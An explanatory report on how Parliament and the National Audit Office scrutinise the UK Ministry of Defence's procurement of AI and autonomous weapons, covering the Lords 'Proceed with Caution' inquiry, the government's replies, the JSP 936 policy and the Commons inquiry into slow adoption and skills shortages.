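# Parliamentary and audit scrutiny of how the UK Ministry of Defence buys AI and autonomous systems

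## Who checks how the Ministry of Defence buys AI, and what powers do they have?

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) buys the armed forces' ships, aircraft, weapons and software, some of which now contain artificial intelligence (AI). Several bodies in or attached to Parliament check how it buys this equipment. A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 on AI in weapons, asking about safety, law and human control. The House of Commons Defence Committee asked whether the ministry can develop AI and get it into service. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, has examined whether the ministry can afford the equipment it plans to buy. The Commons Public Accounts Committee (PAC) questions officials about the NAO's findings.

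The three committees are select committees, cross-party groups of MPs or peers that take evidence and make recommendations. The government must respond to those recommendations but does not have to accept them. Neither the committees nor the NAO can block a contract. Their influence comes from making the ministry explain itself in public.

### How the ministry buys equipment

A purchase starts with a requirement, a statement of what the forces need to be able to do. For most of the past decade, the Front Line Commands (the headquarters of the Navy, Army and Air Force, plus Strategic Command, which ran shared functions such as cyber) wrote the requirements and held most of the money. Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the ministry's buying organisation, then ran the competition, negotiated the contract and managed the supplier. Its *The DES Way* (2017) describes DE&S as an arm's-length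 body that was still part of the MOD, with management freedoms "unique across Government", particularly over its own staff.

The ministry has since rearranged much of this. According to the National Audit Office's *Defence reform*, the outline of a study now under way, the MOD announced reforms in October 2024 that created a National Armaments Director to lead procurement. The reforms also created a Military Strategic Headquarters and gave the Chief of the Defence Staff formal command of the service heads for the first time. Rupert Pearce became National Armaments Director in October 2025. Defence Online (2026) reported that by April 2026 his group was fully established and had merged eight separate procurement budgets. DE&S is now part of that group. Both parliamentary inquiries into AI took evidence about the earlier structure, most of which has gone, so their complaints about who was in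 charge may not apply to the current one.

Once there is a requirement, the project goes through six phases, known by their initials as CADMID:

- Concept: officials work out what might meet the need.
- Assessment: they narrow the options and pin down cost, time and risk.
- Demonstration: the supplier develops the design and proves that it works.
- Manufacture: the supplier builds it.
- In-Service: the forces use it, and somebody maintains and upgrades it.
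- Disposal: the ministry sells or scraps it (for a service, the last phase is Termination).

The approval points generally come at the start and end of the Assessment phase, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Acquisition Lifecycle* (2024). The second is the more important, and is traditionally called Main Gate, according to Overt Defense's *British Defence Acquisition* (2020). The MOD itself gives approval, and the largest projects also need approval from the Treasury. No MP or peer has a say at either point, except as a minister.

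Software is not developed in this order. A software company releases the smallest version that works, collects data from its users, changes the product and releases it again. Industry witnesses said each round takes months or even weeks. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told the Commons inquiry that drones on a battlefield last "only a few weeks before the opposition learns how to defeat them" (House of Commons Defence Committee, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, 2025).

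The phases of CADMID, the Ministry of Defence's acquisition cycle, mean little when applied to AI. Manufacture amounts to copying a file. Demonstration never really finishes, because a retrained model may behave differently and has to be tested again. Officials settle the requirement before Main Gate, the main investment decision, and the threat it describes may have changed by the time anyone signs a contract.

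Software firms have an obvious interest in quicker contracts, but the Ministry of Defence had come to much the same view. Its Integrated Procurement Model, a February 2024 reform, makes "spiral" development the default, which means fielding a minimum usable version early and then improving it in steps. CADMID is also not quite as rigid on paper as its critics suggest. The ministry describes the progression as "typically linear" but allows a project to go back through earlier phases. Repeating the approval, with its business case and fixed sum of money, is probably harder.

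### The 2022 strategy and the bodies it relies on

Both committees measured the Ministry of Defence against its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which Boris Johnson's government published in June 2022. The strategy defines AI broadly, as a family of general-purpose technologies that let machines do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence. This definition covers back-office software as well as weapons.

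The strategy has four objectives. The first is to make the MOD an "AI ready" organisation by training leaders and staff, recruiting specialists and modernising its data and computing. The second is to adopt AI "at pace and scale", partly by rolling out mature techniques now and partly by funding research for later. The third is to strengthen the British companies and universities that work on defence AI, for instance by removing commercial barriers. The fourth is a diplomatic aim to shape how AI develops worldwide, in favour of security, stability and democratic values.

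The ministry deliberately spreads responsibility for AI across the organisation. "There is no single overall owner for AI in Defence," it wrote. Head Office sets policy and defines capability targets, and each part of the organisation pursues the AI most relevant to it. Two specialist bodies are meant to keep this work coherent. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, set up in 2018, writes the policy frameworks for developing and using AI. The Defence AI Centre is the focal point for research and technical questions. Johnson announced the centre in November 2020 and it began work in 2022, with a core team from the ministry's digital branch, DE&S and the defence science laboratory, according to the centre. The House of Commons Defence Committee noted that the centre's head is a one-star officer, the lowest general-officer grade in NATO's ranking.

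No single person is responsible for the ministry's AI work, so a committee has to question several people. When MPs asked about this work in early 2024, they heard from the procurement minister, the second permanent secretary (a senior civil servant) and the deputy commander of Strategic Command.

### What each body may examine, and what it can obtain

The AI in Weapon Systems Committee was one of a handful of Lords committees that are each set up for a single inquiry and cease to exist once they have reported. It dates from 31 January 2023, according to Computer Weekly. The House of Lords' *AI in Weapon Systems Committee* gives its remit as "to consider the use of artificial intelligence in weapon systems", so it covered procurement only where weapons were involved. Witnesses normally attend Lords committees by invitation. This committee took written and oral evidence and received closed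 briefings from the MOD. UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* records that it also visited Cambridge and Scotland.

The Commons Defence Committee is permanent, though its members change with each Parliament. It may examine the spending, administration and policy of the MOD and its associated public bodies. Under Standing Order No. 152 of the House of Commons, it can send for "persons, papers and records" and appoint specialist advisers. Its specialist adviser for the AI inquiry was Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. The committee cannot compel members of either House to attend, including ministers, who come by convention. Civil servants also give evidence, but they do so on behalf of their ministers.

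The AI inquiry began in a sub-committee, which received 22 written submissions and held hearings in February and March 2024. The July 2024 general election stopped the work before the sub-committee could report. The new Defence Committee took over the inquiry, relied on the sub-committee's evidence and published its report in January 2025. The report left out the ethics of lethal weapons because the sub-committee had agreed not to repeat what the Lords had covered.

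The government has two months to reply to a Commons committee's report, a rule printed at the start of reports such as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026). Lords committees expect a reply within the same period. There is no penalty for a late reply. The Defence Committee published the government's answer twelve weeks after its own report, according to the dates in UK Parliament's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence*, though it may have received the answer earlier.

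The National Audit Office (NAO) has much better access to documents. Under the National Audit Act 1983, its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, has a right to the documents that an examination reasonably requires, and may report on whether a department has used its resources economically, efficiently and effectively. The Act bars the auditors from questioning the merits of policy objectives. Individual reports can be narrower still. In its December 2023 report on the Equipment Plan, the MOD's ten-year forecast of equipment costs set against its budget, the NAO examined whether the plan was affordable. It did not consider whether the ministry's equipment spending, or any specific project, was good value for money, so the report does not show whether a particular AI purchase was sensible.

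The PAC takes up the NAO's findings. Its main witness is usually the department's permanent secretary, who as "accounting officer" answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money. The committee then publishes a report, and the government responds to each recommendation in a document called a Treasury Minute. The PAC also follows up by letter. Beyond the Vote (2026) summarises correspondence of 13 July 2026 between the MOD's permanent secretary, Jeremy Pocklington, and the PAC's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, about the progress of procurement reform.

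In this system, the accounting officer, who is the permanent secretary, comes closest to being able to stop spending. If the permanent secretary thinks a minister's spending plan is improper or poor value, they can demand a written instruction. The minister can still go ahead by giving one, but the auditors and the PAC will normally see it.

All of these bodies depend on what the ministry knows and is willing to share. When the Lords committee asked for annual figures on AI spending, the ministry replied in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) that authoritative figures were extremely hard to produce because AI costs are part of larger programmes. It compared the task to pricing the AI inside a smartphone. That is a fair point about accounting, but it means MPs have a formal right to examine spending without knowing how much goes on AI. The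 ministry promised Parliament "suitable information" on classified programmes, but the ministry decides what is suitable. Some unclassified planning is also unavailable. One academic witness told the Commons inquiry that the MOD had not published the implementation plan for its 2022 strategy.

### One recommendation from start to finish

The Lords committee's recommendation on definitions went through every stage of the procedure. The UK has no official definition of an autonomous weapon system, loosely a weapon that can select, detect and engage targets with little or no human intervention. Witnesses raised this in written evidence. Christian Enemark's *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* includes a section on the problem. The software company Palantir urged a definition based on what a weapon does, and offered the American one, which covers any weapon that, once switched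 on, can pick out and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator".

Other witnesses appeared in person. In a UK Parliament transcript of one session, the chair tells three of them that the hearing is being broadcast live, that they can correct factual errors in the draft transcript, and that they can write in afterwards with anything they want to add.

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. It recommended that the government adopt working definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons "without further delay". Its definition of a fully autonomous weapon stays close to the American one, but adds that the system can "identify" targets and that it uses lethal force. The similarity doesn't show that Palantir's submission persuaded the committee, since the American definition was public and well known.

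The Ministry of Defence replied to the committee's recommendations in February 2024. It respected the argument for an official definition but disagreed, and said it had no intention of adopting one "at this time". Its main worry was that others would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons.

The last step was a House of Lords debate on 19 April 2024. Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, moved that the House "takes note" of the report (Parallel Parliament, 2024, reproducing the official record). Such a motion lets peers speak and obliges a minister to respond, but it does not commit the government to anything. By then the committee had finished its work and could not call the minister back.

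### Who answered, and when

Ministers whom the committees questioned in these years had a fair chance of leaving their posts before the government replied. Five people served as defence secretary between January 2023 and December 2026. Ben Wallace, who signed the foreword to the 2022 strategy, left during the Lords inquiry, and the ministry replied to the Lords under Grant Shapps. James Cartlidge, the Conservative procurement minister, gave evidence to the Commons inquiry, but a Labour government replied to it, with a different defence secretary, John Healey.

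When Healey left as Defence Secretary in June 2026, the Defence Investment Plan, meant to fund the programmes of the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, had still not appeared, according to Shephard's *Delays, departures and drama cloud UK defence programmes ahead of absent DIP*. Healey's successor, Dan Jarvis, lasted 39 days. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, then gave the job to Wes Streeting (MercoPress, *Wes Streeting appointed UK Defence Secretary*, 2026). In the same reshuffle, Burnham made Healey Chancellor (Prime Minister's Office, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2026). Healey now runs the Treasury, with which the MOD has to agree its budget.

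Streeting has promised to replace a "complacent peacetime model" of arms buying with a faster one and to bring in more private finance. The long-term plan still has funding gaps, according to The Straits Times' *Britain vows more agile military procurement as seeks private finance* (2026).

- 31 January 2023: the Lords set up the AI in Weapon Systems Committee.
- 31 August 2023: Shapps replaces Wallace as defence secretary.
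- 1 December 2023: the Lords committee publishes *Proceed with Caution*.
- 4 December 2023: the NAO reports on the 2023–2033 Equipment Plan.
- 14 December 2023: the Commons inquiry into defence AI opens.
- February 2024: the government replies to the Lords committee, and the MOD publishes the Integrated Procurement Model.
- 19 April 2024: the Lords debate the report.
- July 2024: Labour wins the general election, Healey becomes defence secretary, and the government launches the Strategic Defence Review.
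- 13 November 2024: the MOD publishes JSP 936, its internal policy on dependable AI.
- 10 January 2025: the Commons Defence Committee reports.
- 4 April 2025: the committee publishes the government's reply.
- June 2025: the government publishes the Strategic Defence Review.
- October 2025: Pearce starts as National Armaments Director.
- 13 April 2026: the MOD announces that the National Armaments Director Group is fully established.
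- 11 June 2026: Healey leaves the government and Jarvis takes over.
- 20 July 2026: Burnham's new government takes office, with Streeting at defence.
- Early December 2026: Streeting promises faster buying and more private investment.

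## What did the Lords committee find about the safety and control of AI weapons?

The AI in Weapon Systems Committee thought the UK should go ahead with AI in weapons, but complained that the Ministry of Defence had not yet turned its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" into working rules. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, contains 36 conclusions and recommendations. The ministry classed eleven of them as dealing with skills, data, procurement and testing.

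The committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023), an account of the committee's report by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. The witnesses included a Palantir executive, academics, and Richard Moyes, who co-ordinates the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The committee's members included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces who advises three companies with an interest in defence AI. Drone Wars UK complained in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) that the members all came from the political and security establishment and called their conclusions "hardly radical", though it found several of them useful.

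Some members worried instead that the risks were being overstated. Houghton told the Lords that some of the expert witnesses were "technical doom-mongers", and that the technical evidence varied widely on how large the risks were and how soon they would arrive. The committee had no test results of its own to settle the question.

### The recommendations and the replies

The Ministry of Defence (2024), in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, answered every recommendation and openly disagreed only about definitions. Elsewhere it tended to agree with the committee's aim and describe work already under way, even where that work fell short of what the committee had asked for.

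| The committee's request | The ministry's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Does not intend to "at this time" | Refused |
| Keep human control at every stage, above all in attacking targets | Already committed, through "context-appropriate human involvement" | Said to be in hand |
| Train operators to understand a system and override it | Agrees; is exploring a licensed trade of AI operators | Accepted |
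| Set standards for testing autonomous weapons | Has robust processes; will update them as necessary | Said to be in hand |
| Show Parliament that legal reviews work for weapons that keep learning | Will review again after "material changes" | Said to be in hand; no threshold given |
| Pay for good data, with independent certification where appropriate | Is seeking data-sharing with allies | Said to be in hand; no answer on certification |
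| Set up an independent committee to overhaul AI procurement | Is already changing its methods; will "examine options" for outside expertise | Said to be in hand; no decision on the committee |
| Publish the ethics panel's papers and a yearly transparency report | Will publish minutes, membership and terms of reference | Mostly accepted |
| Publish annual spending on AI | Is exploring ways to get a better picture | Refused for now |
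| Lead work towards a swift international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons | Existing law is enough; will stay active in UN talks | Refused |
| Lead efforts to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications | Promises human political control, whatever use it makes of AI | Refused in effect |

### Should the UK define an autonomous weapon?

The committee defined a "fully" autonomous weapon as one that needs no further help from an operator once it is switched on, and a "partially" autonomous weapon as one that has some freedom to decide in critical functions such as identifying or engaging a target. It argued that without such definitions the UK could not make meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks. Other states had written flexible definitions.

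In the April 2024 debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Browne said the ministry uses NATO's definition of "autonomous". He said this definition leaves words such as "goals" and "parameters" undefined, so outsiders have to guess what the policy covers. He also cited a warning from Mariarosaria Taddeo, an academic witness, that loose wording lets unscrupulous states develop autonomous weapons without describing them as such.

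The UK used to have a definition of autonomous weapons, and an earlier Lords committee on AI had already complained in 2018 that it hindered international agreement. According to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*, the definition set the bar so high that the UK could adopt weapons that lacked acceptable human control but still fell outside it. Article 36, Moyes's organisation, campaigns on the issue, but the earlier committee had reached a similar view.

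The ministry has given several reasons for not writing a new definition. It first told the committee that a narrow definition could soon be out of date, and that the terms had "acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation", as UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) records. In its formal reply it put more weight on the fear of a treaty ban, and added that the committee's wording depends on what a weapon could do, regardless of the controls its users apply. Under that wording, a ban could still cover a weapon that its owners never allow to act alone.

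The worry that a definition would go out of date is weak, because a government can amend it, and the ministry had already published a five-step scale of autonomy in its 2022 AI strategy. In November 2024, nine months after refusing to adopt a definition, the ministry described an autonomous system in its internal policy JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Such a system takes high-level goals from people and chooses its own course of action without depending on human oversight. The policy contrasts it with an automated system, which performs only pre-programmed actions.

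The objection about potential is stronger. Phalanx, a gun already in service that defends Royal Navy ships against incoming missiles, shows why. Lord Hamilton, a committee member and former defence minister, told the Lords that it can run as a completely automated weapon, finding targets and opening fire. Under the committee's wording, Phalanx in that mode looks fully autonomous, unless shooting at a missile does not count as "lethal force", but under the wording of JSP 936 it is probably just automated. Hamilton said that even the Stop Killer Robots witnesses told the committee their concerns did not apply to Phalanx.

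The ministry had some support among the witnesses on the question of a treaty. Noam Lubell, a law professor, told the committee that principles and rules should apply to whatever systems the forces use, "regardless of how we define them". But the UK was already negotiating over autonomous weapons, a category it would not define. In March 2023 it had co-sponsored draft articles on those that by their nature cannot comply with the laws of war.

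On balance the committee has the stronger case, mainly because nobody can check what ministers tell Parliament about autonomous weapons without a definition. The Earl of Minto, replying for the government in April 2024, said that the UK does not possess fully autonomous weapons and has no intention of developing them. Whether Phalanx counts as one depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. The lack of a definition matters less when buying weapons, since JSP 936 applies to AI at any level of autonomy. In the same debate Baroness Anderson, speaking for Labour, called defence "rarely an ideal area for ambiguity". Labour took office three months later, and the UK still has no official definition.

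### Control, testing and the law

The committee and the ministry agreed that a machine cannot be accountable for an attack, but they differed more on what human control involves. The committee admitted that control is hard to define, because it depends on how complex the system is, how well its operator understands it, and where and for how long it runs. The ministry prefers the term "involvement", and counts every point in a system's life at which a qualified person influences or limits what it does. An engineer who restricts a drone's search area months before a battle is involved in this sense, and so is the officer who launches it. The ministry would allow more autonomy at sea or in high-speed air defence than in a city. That is reasonable, but the ministry set no minimum level of human involvement that a buyer could use to reject a design.

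Earl Attlee, who was not on the committee, gave peers an example of what a machine might miss. A drone finds enemy armoured vehicles parked in the open in a tight square, with their crews sitting round campfires a few hundred metres away. An officer who had read the intelligence summary would see that the unit had given up, but the drone might not. Attlee also pointed out that each side in Ukraine jams the other's drones, and that an army fighting for survival would have to use a weapon that needs no radio link if it had one. He thought a treaty would be hard to negotiate for the same reason. Lord Clement-Jones, a committee member, felt that Attlee had argued against himself, but it can be true both that such a weapon might miss a surrender and that an army would have to use it.

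The committee accepted that it may never be possible to test an autonomous weapon against every situation it could meet. Taddeo had told it, in another session published by UK Parliament, that unpredictability is "intrinsic to the technology" and that better knowledge would not remove it. The committee therefore asked for standards covering data quality, how people and machines work together, and the system's transparency and resilience. The ministry agreed that testing must be rigorous and that a retrained model may need testing again, but it did not promise the standards.

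Legal review is also difficult for weapons that learn after they enter service, because they may come to differ from the weapons the lawyers examined. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The committee wanted thresholds that would trigger a new review. The ministry said that developers could expect repeated reviews and that its process would need to adapt to learning systems, but it did not say how much change counts as "material". Drone Wars UK, otherwise critical of the ministry's reply, gave it some credit for its answers on testing and legal review.

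### Suppliers, data and skills

Perhaps the committee's most awkward finding for anyone buying AI was that the ministry may not be able to inspect the data an outside company used to train a model, or how the company trained it. The ministry can then test the model but has little means of tracing a fault to its source. It replied that it would "examine options" for contracts that require suppliers to disclose this information, and that it was working to state explicitly in all its contracts that it owns its data.

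The committee heard "widespread concern" about procurement generally. It wanted the ministry to set clear criteria for a system before buying it, to keep checking through regular independent audits that the system met them in service, and to make developers support their products throughout their lives. Lord Lisvane, the chair, told Naval Technology that procurement needed a "complete reset". The ministry pointed to Commercial X, a team it created to speed up digital buying. It also agreed that it was short of specialists, whom the committee said it paid about half what private firms offered. To address the shortage, it proposed more flexible allowances, exchanges with industry and a new official in charge of AI talent.

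### Two cheers

Lisvane's verdict in the April 2024 debate was "Two cheers so far". He welcomed six points in the reply, including the commitments on human control and data ownership and the plan to license operators. However, he said the ministry had accepted that Parliament should hold it to account but had not shown how this would work, and that it had given no detail on testing standards. On procurement, he credited the ministry with accepting a recommendation to "explore" an independent body, although the committee had asked it to set one up.

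Lord Mitchell, another member, called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong". He had pushed for a formal mechanism to keep the report up to date, and said the government had ignored the proposal. He noted that Nvidia, the chip designer, had one footnote in the report but was the third most valuable company on the American stock market by the time of the debate.

Lord Stevens thought the committee had asked for too much. He saw no sense in publishing annual AI spending when AI would soon be part of everything, and said the Navy should be told to "proceed with speed". Minto then gave figures of £54 million on AI-specific research in the previous financial year, £115 million over three years, and probably about £400 million on AI outside pure research. The last figure is a rough estimate, but it was more than the ministry had offered the committee in writing two months earlier.

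### What a project team now has to do

The ministry's main answer on putting its principles into practice was JSP 936, which it had promised for early 2024 and published that November. It covers any project in which the ministry's requirements lead to AI, from target recognition to a language model for personnel work. Search engines and low-risk office tools fall outside it. A team has to take these steps:

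1. Get legal advice at the start, and again at later stages where it matters.
2. Identify its organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer, and tell that officer about any project of medium or high risk.
3. List everyone the system could affect, including the targets of military action, and assess the ethical risks.
4. Rate the risk, which decides who must approve the project. Minor and moderate risks stay within the team's own part of the ministry, and major ones go to a department-wide board. Severe and critical ones go to the second permanent secretary, or exceptionally to ministers.
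5. Define the conditions in which the AI should work, set performance targets for them, and show that it meets them. For a civilian robot or drone bought for military use, the team must also test how far performance drops in military conditions.
6. Set out where people exercise control and who is accountable, and revisit this if the use changes.
7. Stop development or use, safely, if the risks become unacceptable.

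When developers hand a system to the forces, the receiving organisation's senior officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. AI in weapons also gets "special attention", and is referred to the ministry's AI policy unit if the ethical risk is high enough.

This answer is much fuller than the one the committee had received in February, but it leaves teams considerable discretion. They may depart from a requirement they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. The covering note describes the policy as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. The approval level also depends on the risk that remains if a team's safeguards work as intended, so a team that overrates its safeguards could have its project reviewed by a more junior body. The House of Commons Defence Committee separately remarked that the policy contains little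 about pace.

The method teams use to arrive at a rating is in Part 2 of the policy, which was not public in July 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of cards for discussing military AI ethics. Suppliers can get some guidance from a handbook published by the Defence AI Centre. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that the handbook indicates how the ministry expects developers to design AI and collect evidence about it.

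### Who checks that the rules work?

Most of the checking happens inside the ministry. Each part of it sends the second permanent secretary a yearly statement on AI ethics, backed by auditable evidence. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first statements, from 17 organisations ranging from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. It describes responsible AI in defence as "at a formative stage". More than half the organisations had introduced training or guidance on AI ethics. All of them reported a shortage of qualified people, and some lacked the experience to judge what suppliers were selling them. They also wanted more consistent contract terms, which suggests that the committee's concern about suppliers still applied nearly two years later.

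These admissions make the summary more believable, but it has large gaps. It leaves out how many projects were assessed, sent up for approval or stopped. It ends with a call for the ministry to act on "the report's recommendations", which the published version does not list. The senior officers' job is to make sure that others test and certify the systems, not to do so themselves.

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel brings in outsiders, including critics, from universities, industry and civil society. It had met six times by February 2024 and ten times by October 2025. The ministry published the minutes of the first six meetings, as the Lords committee had asked. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), from a later meeting, records the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency explaining how they were applying the draft policy, and includes the warning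 that "Responsible AI is not free". The panel can question and advise but does not approve projects. When the ministry replied to the Lords, the panel's chair was the second permanent secretary, who under JSP 936 also approves the riskiest projects and receives the yearly statements.

There is little evidence from outside the ministry. Cockburn and Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, used a structured review of JSP 936's requirements to examine the practical difficulties of applying it. Such a review can identify rules that are hard to follow, but it cannot measure how many projects follow them. In October 2026 the research charity Action on Armed Violence published a broader criticism, *Britain's military AI revolution*, in which Overton (2026) argued that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. The complaint about secrecy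 is the easiest to support from the ministry's own publications, since it has released neither its method for rating risk nor any count of the projects rated.

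## Why do MPs and peers say the ministry buys AI too slowly and lacks skilled people?

The Lords committee asked whether AI weapons would be safe. The House of Commons Defence Committee, reporting thirteen months later, was more troubled that so little AI had reached the armed forces. Its witnesses knew of small trials but few systems in regular use. The committee described a "say-do gap": the Ministry of Defence said AI would transform war, but treated it as "a novelty or a niche interest".

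Much of the case for this criticism came from two written submissions. Keith Dear wrote that senior leaders' speeches rarely said what the ministry wanted, how it would get it or by when, so companies answered with pitches that were "PowerPoint deep". The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, contrasted how often AI came up in policy speeches with the very small number of AI contracts. That comparison may exaggerate the gap, because a count of AI contracts would miss the AI costs that the ministry says are part of larger programmes.

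### Who gave the evidence?

The inquiry held three hearings. At the first, the House of Commons Defence Committee's sub-committee questioned James Black of the research organisation RAND Europe, Simona Soare of Lancaster University and Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal. A week later it heard five witnesses from the defence suppliers Lockheed Martin, Leonardo, Anduril, Palantir and Faculty AI. James Cartlidge, then the procurement minister, came to the last hearing with two ministry colleagues. BAE Systems, Thales and Scale AI were among the companies that sent written evidence.

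Suppliers stood to gain from most of what they asked for, such as quicker contracts and easier access to military data. Their evidence still deserves some weight, partly because the researchers made many of the same complaints and Cartlidge conceded that the ministry was not yet at "the highest level of AI preparedness". The committee gave no figures for how long an AI contract takes to sign or what share of prototypes enter service. It admitted that it had only a partial picture of how Britain compared with similar countries, and Dear said the ministry had no formal way of making the comparison.

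The inquiry left the ethics of AI weapons to the Lords, so few people at these hearings had reason to argue that some of the delay was useful.

### From a speech to a system in service

The committee's findings about procurement make most sense in the order in which a small software company would run into them.

The company first needs to know what the ministry wants to buy. Most witnesses thought the 2022 AI strategy had roughly the right priorities, but several complained that it had few targets. The strategy gave each part of the ministry six months to write its own AI plan or give AI a prominent place in its other plans. Two and a half years later, only the Army had published a full AI strategy. In February 2024, the Defence AI Centre published a "playbook" that describes six kinds of problem AI might help with and gives examples of each, but the House of Commons Defence Committee thought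 it too thin to persuade anyone to invest. Soare said that fewer than one in five British AI start-ups lasts four years, which gives investors reason to be careful.

When a requirement does appear, officials have often fixed too many technical details too early, which rules out a cheaper or cleverer answer. Dear wanted the ministry to "contract for outcomes" instead. For instance, it might ask for a harbour clear of mines and let bidders choose between a crewed ship and a team of drones. But the ministry would then have to compare the ship with the drones, which takes more technical judgement than checking a bid against a list.

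Stringer described the next stage, the contract, as lawyers on both sides arguing over the 20 years of a programme before "a big bit of plant" arrives. The large established contractors, known as "primes", can survive this, but a start-up needs regular work or cash. Black added that the ministry has less power over newer companies. It is the primes' main customer, but firms that also sell to civilians have many customers and can sell elsewhere. Commercial X, the ministry's team for quicker digital buying, received some praise, and Palantir found it "less risk-averse" than the rest of the department.

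A company with a contract may still be unable to see the data. Andrew van der Lem of Faculty AI said that a newcomer to defence cannot provide a solution if its staff have to wait too long for security clearance. But Faculty said in written evidence that clearance had recently become quicker, and that the remaining obstacle was getting a small firm's computer systems certified as secure. Somebody with clearance often has to label the data before it can be used to train a model, and much of it belongs to contractors or allies.

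Software that handles classified data also needs classified computing. In its strategy, the ministry promised cloud hosting (shared computing power accessed over a network) for information classified Secret by the end of 2022. It missed that deadline, one of the few in the strategy. Palantir told the inquiry that the new target was the end of 2024. Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second permanent secretary, said that a Secret cloud on the ministry's own premises had been running since early 2023, but did not say how useful it was for developing AI. He and Palantir may have been describing different systems. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee had already found that the ministry was struggling with its largest digital programmes.

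Even a working prototype may not lead to large orders. The ministry's innovation body, the Defence and Security Accelerator, gives grants to companies with promising ideas, but witnesses said very few of the small companies it funded had gone on to sell at scale. Dear wanted the ministry to act as a "first customer" and support new firms between a successful trial and a large order.

All of this is plausible, but the evidence is not enough to establish which obstacle matters most. If Faculty is right that clearance was already improving, the lack of money for production may now matter more.

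### "AI-ready" or "AI-native"?

The strategy set out to make the ministry "AI ready". Neil Morphett of Lockheed Martin said the ministry probably was not ready, and that quite a lot of the organisation would be happy if AI went away. The House of Commons Defence Committee agreed that the ministry was not ready, but thought readiness was the wrong aim because the technology keeps changing and preparation can never be finished. It wanted the ministry to become "AI-native", meaning that staff would instinctively turn to AI when they had a problem to solve.

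This is a sensible description of a good technology company, but it is a poor target because it is hard to tell whether an organisation is "native" to something. It would be even harder to measure than the objectives the committee had just criticised as unmeasurable. The strategy's own tests of readiness can at least be checked. They include whether a unit has usable data and enough computing power, and whether it can build, test and update models quickly enough.

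### Pay, careers and the people who decide

Witnesses agreed that the ministry pays AI specialists well below the market rate. Lincoln replied that a new pay framework for digital staff offered "the median private sector rate", with up to £18,000 a year extra for civil servants in three grades below the most senior. Both could be true, because the median for digital jobs is probably much lower than the salary of someone who can build advanced AI models. The supplement also leaves out uniformed specialists, who Stringer thought would never stay for 20 years on military pay.

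Higher civil service pay alone would not solve the skills shortage. Toby Breckon, a computer scientist at Durham University, wrote that his postgraduates often go to well-paid jobs in city centres, with flexible hours and freedom to publish their research. Secret work offers little of this. Many people who study or work on AI in Britain are foreign nationals, which can rule them out of sensitive projects. Defence companies also have trouble competing for staff because they bid against one another on price, which holds down wages.

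Several witnesses suggested bringing in skilled people temporarily rather than trying to keep them. Soare proposed recruiting specialists from industry for four to six years at a time. The Haythornthwaite Review, a 2023 study of careers in the armed forces, had also recommended letting people leave for a while and return. Simon Harwood of Leonardo liked the idea but said earlier attempts had proved difficult, and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, the deputy head of Strategic Command, accepted that the changes could be faster. In June 2024, two years after the strategy, the ministry appointed someone to lead on AI talent. It had still not finished its promised framework of AI skills that December.

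Senior leaders had received little training in AI. Lincoln said about forty of them had taken a digital course, but only one session covered AI at that point.

RAND Europe said that technical knowledge of AI is concentrated in the Defence AI Centre and the defence science laboratory, while the officials who decide what to buy sit in the Navy, Army and Air Force commands. A buyer who cannot judge a supplier's claims has to accept them on trust or reject them. This lack of expertise may also be one reason for over-specified requirements, since it is easier to check a product against a detailed list than to judge its results.

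### What the committee wanted done

Three of the recommendations would change who pays, who plans and who is in charge.

The House of Commons Defence Committee asked for a fund to turn successful prototypes into equipment in service. It named no sum but wanted the money to come from the existing procurement budget, so the ministry would have to spend less on something else. The committee also asked the ministry to map the skills that British defence AI needs now and later, and where the shortages are. Without that map, it is hard to tell whether a pay supplement is going to the right people.

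Finally, it wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, to lead their transformation, with AI as a major part of the job. Witnesses had disagreed about this. The engineering firms KBR and Frazer-Nash wanted a senior, named official to coordinate the work. The committee sided with Stringer, who thought that a post for AI alone would produce "a lot of conferences" and that only the Chief of the Defence Staff could make the three services build to a common plan. The obvious risk is that the Chief of the Defence Staff has many other duties.

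A smaller recommendation was that the Defence AI Centre should have its own building. Industry witnesses had been unsure where the centre was or whether it had premises.

### Would faster buying make AI less safe?

The ministry responded to criticism of its speed with the Integrated Procurement Model of February 2024, a "spiral" approach in which it fields equipment early and improves it later. A mine-hunting drone, for example, might at first find only common types of mine in calm water. The crew would collect sonar data while using it, and the supplier would use that data to retrain the software and deliver a better version. Under the model, the ministry also promised new types of contract and independent advice before a major programme reaches its first formal phase. It expected to have the model in place by the end of 2025, but said the change in culture would take longer.

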